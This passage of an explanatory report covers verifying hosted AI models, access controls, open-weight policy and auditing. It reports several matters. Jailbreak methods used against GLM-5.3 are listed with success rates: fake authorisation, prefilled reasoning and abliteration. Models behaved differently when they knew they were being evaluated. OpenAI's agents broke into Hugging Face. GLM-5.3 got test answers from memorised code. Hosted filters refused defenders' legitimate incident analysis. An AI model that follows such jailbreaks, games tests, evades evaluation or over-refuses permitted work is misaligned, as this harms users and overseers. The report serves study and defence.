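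In a test on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, and the client needed 12.44 milliseconds to check a proof of about 3.4 megabytes. On the same machine, zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the entire calculation, took 388.3 seconds to produce its proof. The spot check is tens of thousands of times faster because it covers only a tiny part of the calculation.

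That is enough to catch a host that simply runs another model. On 25 texts, the traces of Llama-2-7B's chat and base versions differed measurably in every block of layers, although their weights are very similar. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces matching the committed weights, and every attempt on Llama failed.

A host that cheats more subtly could still escape detection. If it falsifies one node in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that node, so the client would need to check about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. The client also has to trust that the published commitment belongs to the right model. Each check reveals some of the weights, so a developer that wants to keep them secret can't offer this version to everybody.

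Their other protocol uses two servers that both hold the model. If the servers give the same answer, the client accepts it. If they disagree, a referee finds the first point at which their calculations differ:

1. Each server commits to its full trace, listed in order.
2. The referee compares the two traces at the midpoint. If they match up to there, the disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first.
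3. The referee halves the remaining stretch in the same way until a single node is left.
4. The referee recalculates that node from the committed weights and rejects the server that got it wrong.

This takes about 30 rounds for a trace of a billion nodes. The referee never has to run the model, but somebody has to pay for running it twice. The method fails if both servers report the same false result, so it suits independent hosts better than two machines owned by one company. Both servers also have to calculate in exactly the same way, or rounding will produce different results even when both run the model correctly. The method also requires at least two complete copies of the weights.

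### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation with secret inputs gave a certain result, without revealing those inputs. The host can use one to prove that the committed weights produced a particular answer to a question, without revealing the weights.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to support claims about a model's test scores. They convert the model into a list of equations, run it on a set of test questions and generate a proof for each answer. Every proof contains the same fingerprint of the weights. A customer can then ask for a proof of an everyday answer and compare the fingerprints. If they match, the same model produced the test results and the customer's answer, so an auditor can tie its findings to the model that customers use.

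The proofs are convincing because two different polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1, are unlikely to have the same value at a random point. The host encodes the numbers in its calculation as polynomials, and a mistake anywhere produces a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree one million have the same value at no more than a million points. If the checker compares them at a random point among 2^124 possibilities, the range Solberg's system uses for this step, the probability of missing the mistake is about 5 in 10^32. The check is therefore very likely to catch even a single false node, which a path check can miss.

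The obstacle has been the amount of computation that proofs require. South and colleagues produced them only for small models, including a small imitation of GPT-2. In March 2026, *NanoZK* still estimated proving times at the size of GPT-2 partly by extrapolation. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's reported speed, proving that many tokens takes about nine seconds of processor time.

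The table compares FlashProve with zkLLM and with Sable, which Solberg built at MoonMath.ai. The three ran on different graphics processors, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B |
| One proof covers | One run of the model | 4,096 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
| Time to prove | 388 seconds | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch |
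| Size of proof | 0.18 MB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Proving an answer still takes far more computation than producing it. Solberg estimates that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead per processor at about 72 times on average and 94 times under the heaviest load, compared with ordinary software running the same model. The host also spends 39 minutes preparing each model, and that preparation covers about 16 million requests.

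However, few answers need a proof. South and colleagues suggest that the host answer immediately and prove only the answers that a customer or auditor later challenges. If auditors challenge 300 answers in a million and each proof costs 94 times as much as producing the answer, the proofs add about 3% to the host's computing bill. The host must sign its answers so that it can't change them after the challenge, and a missing proof has to count as a failure.

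A more awkward problem is that these systems don't prove the calculation that hosts normally run. They replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers, so every step has exactly one correct result. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version of a model matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same token as the original 86.3% of the time. The loss of quality may be small, since his whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. But a host that wants to be able to prove any answer must always serve everyone the whole-number version.

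Solberg, who is describing a competitor, writes that by default each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard, and Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to speed. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use, and a host could cut a reply short without the proof failing. Sable covers the whole reply, including sampling and where the reply ends, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would expose the weights of a closed model.

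Song, an independent researcher, wants hosts to keep their ordinary floating-point service and prove only randomly chosen blocks of each calculation, within a tolerance for rounding. The spot-check formula applies again, with the fraction of bad computation in place of f. Song's default settings require 315 samples, far more than the formula gives for an honest draw, because a host could keep redrawing until it got favourable samples. At these settings, a host could still skip almost half of the computation in every answer and pass. Lowering that share to 10% requires 2,073 samples and 6.6 times as much work per proof. Song reports a proving time of 450 seconds for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion weights, so the approach is far from practical for a leading model.

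People who rely on these proofs have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proofs, but not the host or a chip maker. Anthropic formally verified a slow version of FlashProve's checker, and the fast version agreed with it on every test proof. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match. Infobae reports that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about the weights.

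Nobody seems close to offering such proofs to customers. Attestable, a start-up that raised $20 million, claims to handle texts of up to 16,000 tokens, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the company calls its benchmarks alpha results. Infobae reports that Attestable has not published its code. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve for now.

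### Secure chips

Attestation is much cheaper because a chip vouches for the software instead of anyone proving the calculation. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. A user's device sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old signature.
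4. The device checks the signature against the certificate and the fingerprint against a list of approved software.
5. If both are correct, the device sends its request in encrypted form, and only the approved software can read it.

Apple has used this method since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple records the fingerprint of each software release in a public log whose entries it can't quietly remove, and lets researchers inspect the software. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers running a listed release can read it. Apple built the system to protect users' data, but a host could use the same mechanism to identify a model if the approved software compared the weights with a published fingerprint before loading them.

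This method works at the scale of commercial services. Phala, a company that sells this kind of secured computing, reported in 2024 that the method slowed most requests on Nvidia's H100 processors by less than 7%, in tests on models with 8 to 70 billion weights. The software can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and random sampling, because nobody has to repeat the calculation to check it.

In return, users have to trust the chip, which Song says involves trusting the manufacturer's keys, the built-in software and the chip's resistance to attackers who deduce secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Researchers have repeatedly broken secure chips through design flaws or physical tampering, and a host has physical access to its own machines. Apple makes the chips, runs the servers and writes the phone software that checks them.

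Attestation also identifies only which program is running. Someone has to read that program to confirm that it does what the host claims, and do so again after every update.

### Safeguards, logs and other copies

The methods differ most in how much they can show beyond the calculation itself.

| Method | Right weights | Correct computation | Safeguards on | Complete log | No other copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
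| Tests on answers | Probably, if the auditor has the weights | Large deviations only | Only if the answers change | No | No |
| Random path checks | Yes, against a swapped model | Not against a skilled cheat | No | No | No |
| Two servers and a referee | Yes, if one is honest | Yes, if one is honest | Only inside the agreed calculation | No | No, and it needs two |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes | Yes, for the version proved | Only inside the proved calculation | No | No |
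| Secure chips | Yes, if the chip is sound | Yes, if the program is correct | Yes, on that machine | Only for that machine | No |

Safeguards are often separate from the model. Hidden instructions may specify what the model should refuse, and a second model may screen its answers. A proof covers these safeguards only if the host has committed to them and included them in the calculation. Song's commitment covers hidden instructions, so a host can't swap them unnoticed, but the first version leaves out separate screening models, which would need their own commitments and proofs. Secure chips can cover screening more easily, because the approved program can block any answer that hasn't passed it.

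Proving that a log is complete is harder, because a proof about one answer can't show that there were no others. The host could give every user a signed receipt and publish a commitment to its log each day, so that users could check whether their requests appear. If the host leaves out a fraction f of requests at random, the spot-check formula gives the probability that n of these checks expose it. But the requests that matter most may come from people who want them kept out of the log, including the host's own staff, and they won't complain. A secure chip could record each request before releasing the answer, but a host with another copy of the weights could run the same model on a machine that records nothing.

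No proof about a computation can rule out a spare copy of the model. Suppose two companies run identical services, but one has deleted every spare copy of its model and the other keeps one on a disk in a safe. Both services use the same weights and give the same answers, so both can produce the same proofs, and a checker cannot tell them apart. Song makes the related point that a proof establishes that the host has a valid record of the calculation, not which processor carried it out.

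A developer could narrow the problem by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them, which would make a stolen file useless without one of those chips. This protects only copies made after the encryption. Unless training also took place on such chips, the weights existed in readable form during training, and the developer can't prove that nobody saved them then.

Outsiders can still look for physical evidence. Speakers at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on checking AI systems without full access to them, discussed analog sensors alongside cryptographic proofs and secure chips. Sensors that measure a building's power use or heat might reveal a large computation that the host hasn't declared, but they would not reveal a file on a hard drive. Inspectors are therefore more likely to discover a secret copy that is serving many users than one that is only being stored.

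## Deciding who may use the model and for what

Each time a request arrives, a host can decide whether the sender may use the model, whereas a developer that publishes weights decides only once, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on. But even a host that can prove its safeguards are on has to tell dangerous users from legitimate ones.

### Controls on a running service

A host can check customers' identities when they open an account and place them in tiers with different permissions. A filter, often a smaller AI model, can block requests that look dangerous, and another can screen the answers. The host can also limit how many requests an account makes, search past requests for suspicious patterns, and change any of these rules while the service is running.

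| Control | What a host can do | What a publisher of weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Check every customer | Check the first people to download the file |
| Tiers | Give vetted users abilities that others lack | Offer tiers on its own service only |
| Filters | Screen every request and answer | Supply a filter that users can leave out |
| Rate limits | Cap the requests from each account | Nothing |
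| Monitoring | Compare requests over weeks or between accounts | Nothing, since it never sees the requests |
| New rules | Apply them to the next request | Apply them to future models |

Researchers are working on open-weight models whose safeguards survive retraining, but a recent preprint found that no current approach withstands every attack, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). A company that runs an open-weight model can add filters for its own staff, but a criminal who runs the same model won't add them.

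Rate limits matter because an attacker may need many attempts. Suppose each attempt to exploit a software flaw has a 12% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.88^3, or about 32%, in three attempts and about 92% in 20. A host could suspend the account after three attempts, but someone with the weights can keep trying for as long as they can pay for computing.

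Monitoring can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from any single request. For example, a customer might ask for a list of a company's public servers, then for a program that tests logins, and then for help hiding the program's traffic. An engineer might have a good reason to make any one of these requests, but together they look more suspicious.

Customers can avoid this by using several accounts, as the resellers did in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described. Identity checks help against that tactic, but they don't stop customers from dividing the work among models from different companies. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* warns that users with access to several models can evade safety controls by choosing the least restricted one.

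### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used several of these controls when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release.

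OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. The first users were a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow within days. OpenAI reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

Anthropic also limits Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, to vetted organisations, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. A host can therefore sell a model widely without offering its most dangerous capabilities to everyone.

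OpenAI has changed its access rules as its models have improved. In April 2026, its Trusted Access for Cyber programme asked users for a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Cyber-Specialized Model Variant And Policy Tuning* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two new tiers for approved defenders and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

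An ID check shows who a customer is, but not what they intend to do. Strict filters block people with good intentions too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, as companies tried to help them without also helping attackers.

### Amodei's case for control

In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

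Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His concern about more capable ones, much the same as in his 2023 warning to Congress, was that "it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage".

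US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Amodei argued that this would do nothing about misuse, because the people who carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greater worry was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

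Amodei supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wants the tests to determine whether open release adds risk and whether new training methods can reduce it. He writes that the tests would need to be global, so China would have to agree to them.

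Mandatory tests would achieve little if a developer could fail them and publish anyway. If developers had to keep the weights of a failed model private, the rule would ban open release of that model. Amodei's position is therefore compatible with strict limits on the most capable open models, even though he rejects a ban on all open models.

Amodei and the signatories also disagree about who gains more from wide access. The letter claims that defenders do, while Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to gain more. In his strongest example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, but developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's comparison with open-source software works better for hacking than for biology, because a programmer who fixes a flaw can send the fix to every user.

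Amodei says testing before release should settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps with an attack or a defence, but they can't show how many attackers will use the model or how quickly hospitals will install updates.

Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible. But the firm warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. It would base regulation on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone.

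### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic supported its argument with evidence in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in August and compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders through the Project Glasswing programme. Those defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

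GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed similarly at writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. On ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) also describes an internal test in which GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6. The earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

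In another experiment, researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. The model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. Researchers also gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about two known flaws and had it combine them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model work, at a cost of $20.40.

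Fasano and colleagues then tried to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* gives the results:

| Method | How often GLM-5.3 took part in harmful work |
|---|---|
| Pretending that the task was an authorised security exercise | 64% |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning so that it seemed to have judged the request safe | 92% |
| Altering the weights to weaken refusals | 100% |

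ITmedia cautions that the percentages come from different conditions and don't mean that the safeguards always fail.

The third method, called abliteration, took about 2,200 processor-hours and cost about $4,400. On three standard sets of harmful requests, the altered model refused only about 3%, 2% and 12% of the requests. Its scientific ability was unchanged, and its hacking scores fell by only a few percent on some tests. The alteration has to be paid for only once, since anyone can share the altered file.

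None of the attacks worked against Claude with its safeguards on, partly because Claude is a hosted model. Its customers can't alter the weights, and a host can stop them from writing the model's reasoning. But the 64% result came about because GLM-5.3 was easier to deceive than Claude. Open weights don't explain it, since customers of a hosted model can also falsely claim that a request is part of an authorised exercise.

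Z.ai had defended its approach before Anthropic published the report. According to The Standard, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers shouldn't control them. It delayed the public release by about two weeks to assess and strengthen the model's safeguards, and planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai can enforce these controls on its own service, but not on a downloaded copy.

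Z.ai's results also suggest a larger gap than Anthropic's do. Z.ai reported ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for the newer Mythos 5. These scores are far higher than Anthropic's, presumably because Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Anthropic already had a stronger model than Mythos Preview, the restricted model that GLM-5.3 appears close to.

Independent testers agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for an open-weight model. Irregular, an AI security company, tested it on 13 simulated multi-step cyberattacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the tests were not identical. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3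 was about four months behind the leading US systems.

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Such tests may therefore overstate how well the model finds flaws in unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

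Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* is more sceptical of the report. It notes that Anthropic sells closed models and is preparing for a stock-market listing, that altered open-weight models are already common on Hugging Face, and that running GLM-5.3 takes enormous computing power. The cost will exclude many amateurs, but not well-funded criminals. The wide availability of altered models makes Anthropic's finding less surprising, but it also shows how little a publisher's safeguards restrict users.

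DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants, because Kimi K3 never gained full control on ExploitBench. But GLM-5.3 completed 50 exploits on the same benchmark, which weakens that argument. Anthropic's results, however, come from isolated tests and don't show how much damage attackers would do with the model.

### The refusal of Hugging Face's defenders

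Filters on hosted models can also obstruct the people they are meant to protect. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its security staff wanted to use an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and exploit code. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

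The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the login details the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

A filter that checks only the text of a request can't distinguish between people who send the same text for different purposes. Suppose 1,000 people submit similar attack logs, 990 to investigate a break-in and 10 to learn how to carry one out. If nothing in the texts distinguishes the two groups, the filter can't allow the 990 requests without also allowing the 10. A more intelligent filter would have the same problem, because the information it needs isn't in the text.

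Asking users to explain their requests doesn't solve this, because attackers can lie, as Anthropic's researchers did to GLM-5.3. A filter that accepted Hugging Face's honest explanation might also accept an attacker's false one.

The host could accept dangerous material in a request but block working exploits in the answer. Hugging Face, for example, needed a timeline and a list of stolen credentials, neither of which requires new attack code. This policy would help with many investigations, but not when defenders need to rebuild an exploit to test a repair. An attacker could also learn something from a clear explanation of someone else's attack.

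GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because its safeguards were permissive. CAISI found that they allowed help with developing exploits, so the model could also help Hugging Face's attackers. Hugging Face wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to prepare a capable model on their own hardware before they need one.

If every model as capable as GLM-5.2 had been network-only, Hugging Face would have had no such fallback. Its staff would have had to persuade a host to make an exception while dealing with the attack. A network-only system therefore needs a way to recognise legitimate defenders quickly.

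### Verified claims about who is asking

OpenMined proposes that users send the host evidence along with their requests. Hugging Face could have submitted verifiable claims that it was Hugging Face, that the logs came from its own systems and that it was investigating an incident. The host could then have made a narrow exception for analyzing those logs while still refusing similar requests from strangers. OpenMined calls the missing check "input verification".

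Digital signatures could support the first two claims. Hugging Face would register a public key with the host in advance and sign its requests with the matching secret key. Its servers could also sign each log entry when writing it, so the host could check where the entry came from and whether anyone had changed it.

But Hugging Face's attackers had stolen credentials and moved through several of its internal systems. If the signing keys had been on those systems, the attackers could have signed requests in the company's name. A company would need to keep its request-signing key on separate equipment, with someone available to use it during an emergency. A signature on a log entry also proves less if the attacker controlled the server when it wrote the entry.

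No signature can prove the third claim, that the user's purpose is defensive. An employee could submit genuine logs and then use the answer to attack another company. The host could reduce this risk by limiting the exception to one task and a few hours, and by continuing to block requests for new exploits. Someone who stole the account could then do less damage than if its owner had permanent access to a less restricted model.

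Hosts have to do most of their checking before an attack. Intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, when a slow approval process might have been useless. Large companies can register with every major host in advance, but a small clinic may not know that it needs to. Industry associations or national cybersecurity agencies could vouch for small organisations, although hosts would have to trust their checks.

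OpenMined says its approach would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion, and the host would still decide whether to grant the exception. It develops this technology and is looking for partners, so it has an interest in presenting the incident as a verification problem. It is still right about why the host refused, since the models could have analysed the logs but the host had no reason to trust the sender. Verified claims don't address Hugging Face's other reason for preferring a local model, which was to keep attacker data and credentials on its own systems.

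### The privacy cost of monitoring

Hosts that monitor for misuse may see medical records, legal advice or passwords in security logs. Identity checks create more sensitive records, such as photos of passports. Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis and regulated work among the legitimate professional uses of open models.

Even an accurate filter will flag many innocent people if misuse is rare. Suppose a host receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 99 malicious requests and 9,999 innocent ones. If employees read everything the filter flags, about 99% of what they read will be innocent.

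A second automatic filter could recheck the flagged requests before an employee sees them. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, it would leave about 98 malicious requests and 100 innocent ones. In practice, both filters would probably misclassify some of the same material, such as real attack logs from defenders, so the improvement would be smaller.

The secure chips described above could protect the remaining requests. The host would run the model and its filters inside approved software that encrypts conversations and releases only those the filters flag. This would stop employees from browsing other conversations, but every false alarm would still expose someone's data.

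Hosts could also keep less information. Deleting conversations after a day would limit the damage from a data breach, but it would hide misuse that develops over several weeks. Keeping only a risk score for each request would preserve some evidence of that pattern without storing the text, but investigators would have less to examine, and wrongly suspended customers would find it harder to prove the mistake.

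A host can recognise a returning customer without knowing their name. An outside organisation could check each person's identity and issue them one digital credential, using cryptography that prevents the organisation from tracing how the credential is used. The host would see the same pseudonym each time, which would be enough to enforce rate limits and bans. But if each host saw a different pseudonym for the same person, the hosts couldn't easily detect someone who split an attack across several services.

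Tiered access can limit how many people give up their privacy. A host could require identity checks and longer records only for its most dangerous capabilities, and let people who want help with a letter use the model under lighter rules. It would still have to screen ordinary requests for attempts to reach the restricted capabilities. Even with these measures, organisations that can't let their data leave their premises would need a model on their own hardware.

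## Auditing a model that cannot be downloaded

Auditors can examine a model or how people use it. To audit the model, they find out what it can do and how it works inside, for example whether it can write a working exploit and what makes it refuse. To audit its use, they review what people asked, what the model answered and what it did with its tools, for example to find out whether somebody used it to break into a clinic's network.

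Releasing a model's weights makes the model easier to audit but its use harder to audit. Anyone with the hardware can test an open-weight model, examine its internals and publish the results without asking permission, but nobody can see what everyone else does with their copies. When a model is hosted, every request passes through the host's machines, so the host can log how it is used. Outsiders need the host's cooperation to see those logs, or to learn more about the model than a customer can by querying it.

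### What each level of access allows

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) classifies the ways researchers work with a model. The table lists the main ones, each with an example of a test it makes possible.

| What the auditor gets | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Count how often the model completes a hacking task or refuses it |
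| The probability of each possible next token | Find out how close the model came to giving a different answer |
| Activations, the numbers inside the model as it handles a request | Look for signs that the model has recognised a test |
| The ability to change activations | Switch off part of the model and see whether a behaviour disappears |
| Fine-tuning, which is further training | Find out whether the model still has an ability that it refuses to use |
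| Full weights | Run any of these tests without the host |
| Training data and earlier versions | Find out when and why a behaviour appeared |

Probabilities can reveal behaviour too rare to show up in a sample of answers. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" instead of a refusal. An auditor who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals (0.999^100). With access to the probabilities, the auditor can see the 0.1% chance in a single request, before an attacker finds it by asking thousands of times.

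To find out which of these levels of access safety researchers need, Bucknall and Trager analysed 66 papers, collected in April 2023, and interviewed 12 researchers. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' behaviour relied on an API alone, but none of the 25 on models' inner workings did. Those 25 papers used open-weight models or models that the researchers' own organisation had built.

Company researchers used their own organisation's models in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics did so in one of 18. The sample probably exaggerates the difference, because Bucknall and Trager started with publications from five AI companies and research groups and then added papers that cited them. But the interviews also support the finding that company researchers had an advantage in access. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access often determined which projects they pursued.

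Eight interviewees also complained that companies revealed too little about their models. One researcher had attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, and learned after publication that the developer had not used it on that model. Bucknall and Trager proposed "research APIs" that would give trusted researchers token probabilities, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, and continued access to old versions after an update.

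In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors need to do more than prompt a model and read its answers. Auditors with access to a model's inner workings can mount stronger attacks. For example, they can calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer, while an ordinary customer would have to guess. Casper and colleagues also recommended showing auditors the training data, the code and the developer's own test results. They wanted every audit to state what access the auditors had, because readers need this to interpret the results.

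*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends question-and-answer access as the minimum for every audit. It warns that broader access can expose trade secrets or help attackers, and argues that question-and-answer results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong, because a dishonest host or the model itself can treat test questions differently, and an auditor who sees only the answers may not notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which models behaved differently when they were aware of being evaluated.

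Companies were slow to give outside researchers more access. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, looked at six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Many of their APIs allowed fine-tuning, but researchers often couldn't reach the model without its filters or tell exactly which version they were testing. Developers could also suspend researchers' accounts for testing safeguards, and few had a proper appeals process. Because developers chose who got special access, they could favour research that posed less of a commercial threat.

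Auditors of a hosted model also have to send their questions to the host, which could train its next model to do well on them. Cryptography can prevent this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test whose secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity and government tests.

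### Experiments on a remote model

The National Deep Inference Fabric gives outsiders most of the levels in the table without giving them the weights. As Bau describes it, an experiment works like this:

1. The researcher writes a short program that names a model, a text to run through it, and changes to make at particular layers.
2. Software called NNsight turns the program into instructions and sends them to the server.
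3. The server runs the model and carries out the researcher's instructions at the chosen layers.
4. The server returns only the results that the researcher asked it to save.

An auditor cannot learn from a model's answers alone which part of the model makes it refuse dangerous requests. With access to the activations, the auditor can save those from a harmless request, then run a dangerous request and replace its activations with the saved ones, one layer at a time. If the model stops refusing when the auditor replaces the activations at layer 40, that layer probably contributes to the refusal.

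A cap on outgoing data slows the theft of weights from any host. It would not hinder most of these researchers, because they can analyze the model on the server and then download a few numbers.

The service is so far built around open-weight models, so it doesn't yet help anyone audit a closed one. A company that adopted the same method would have to choose its users carefully, because a person who can switch off parts of a model can also switch off its refusals. The auditors would also have to trust the company, since it could run their experiments on a different model from the one it sells.

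Even a perfect service of this kind would cover only the model, so auditors would not learn what data the developer trained the model on, what filters surround it or how customers use it.

### What the host's logs can show

After an incident, investigators need records of what the model did. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could log what happened on its own systems, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. If the attackers had instead run downloaded weights on their own computers, only they would have had the transcripts, and they could have deleted them.

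In August, two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the incident at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read in the time available, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledge in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' findings often lacked key details or were wrong. The logs made the inquiry possible, but OpenAI decided who could see them and for how long.

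Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposal for future incidents, in which investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. A host can provide all of this, none of which comes with downloaded weights.

Those transcripts came from a company's own agents, and outsiders know much less about what customers do. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that none of the developers they studied shared information about usage trends. Hosts have a good reason to keep conversations private, but they could still answer questions about them. An auditor could ask how many accounts requested help with a certain kind of attack and how many of those requests the filters blocked. The host would run the search on its own machines and return only totals, leaving out any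 small enough to identify a customer. The auditor would still need assurance that the host's logs were complete.

### Evaluators inside the companies

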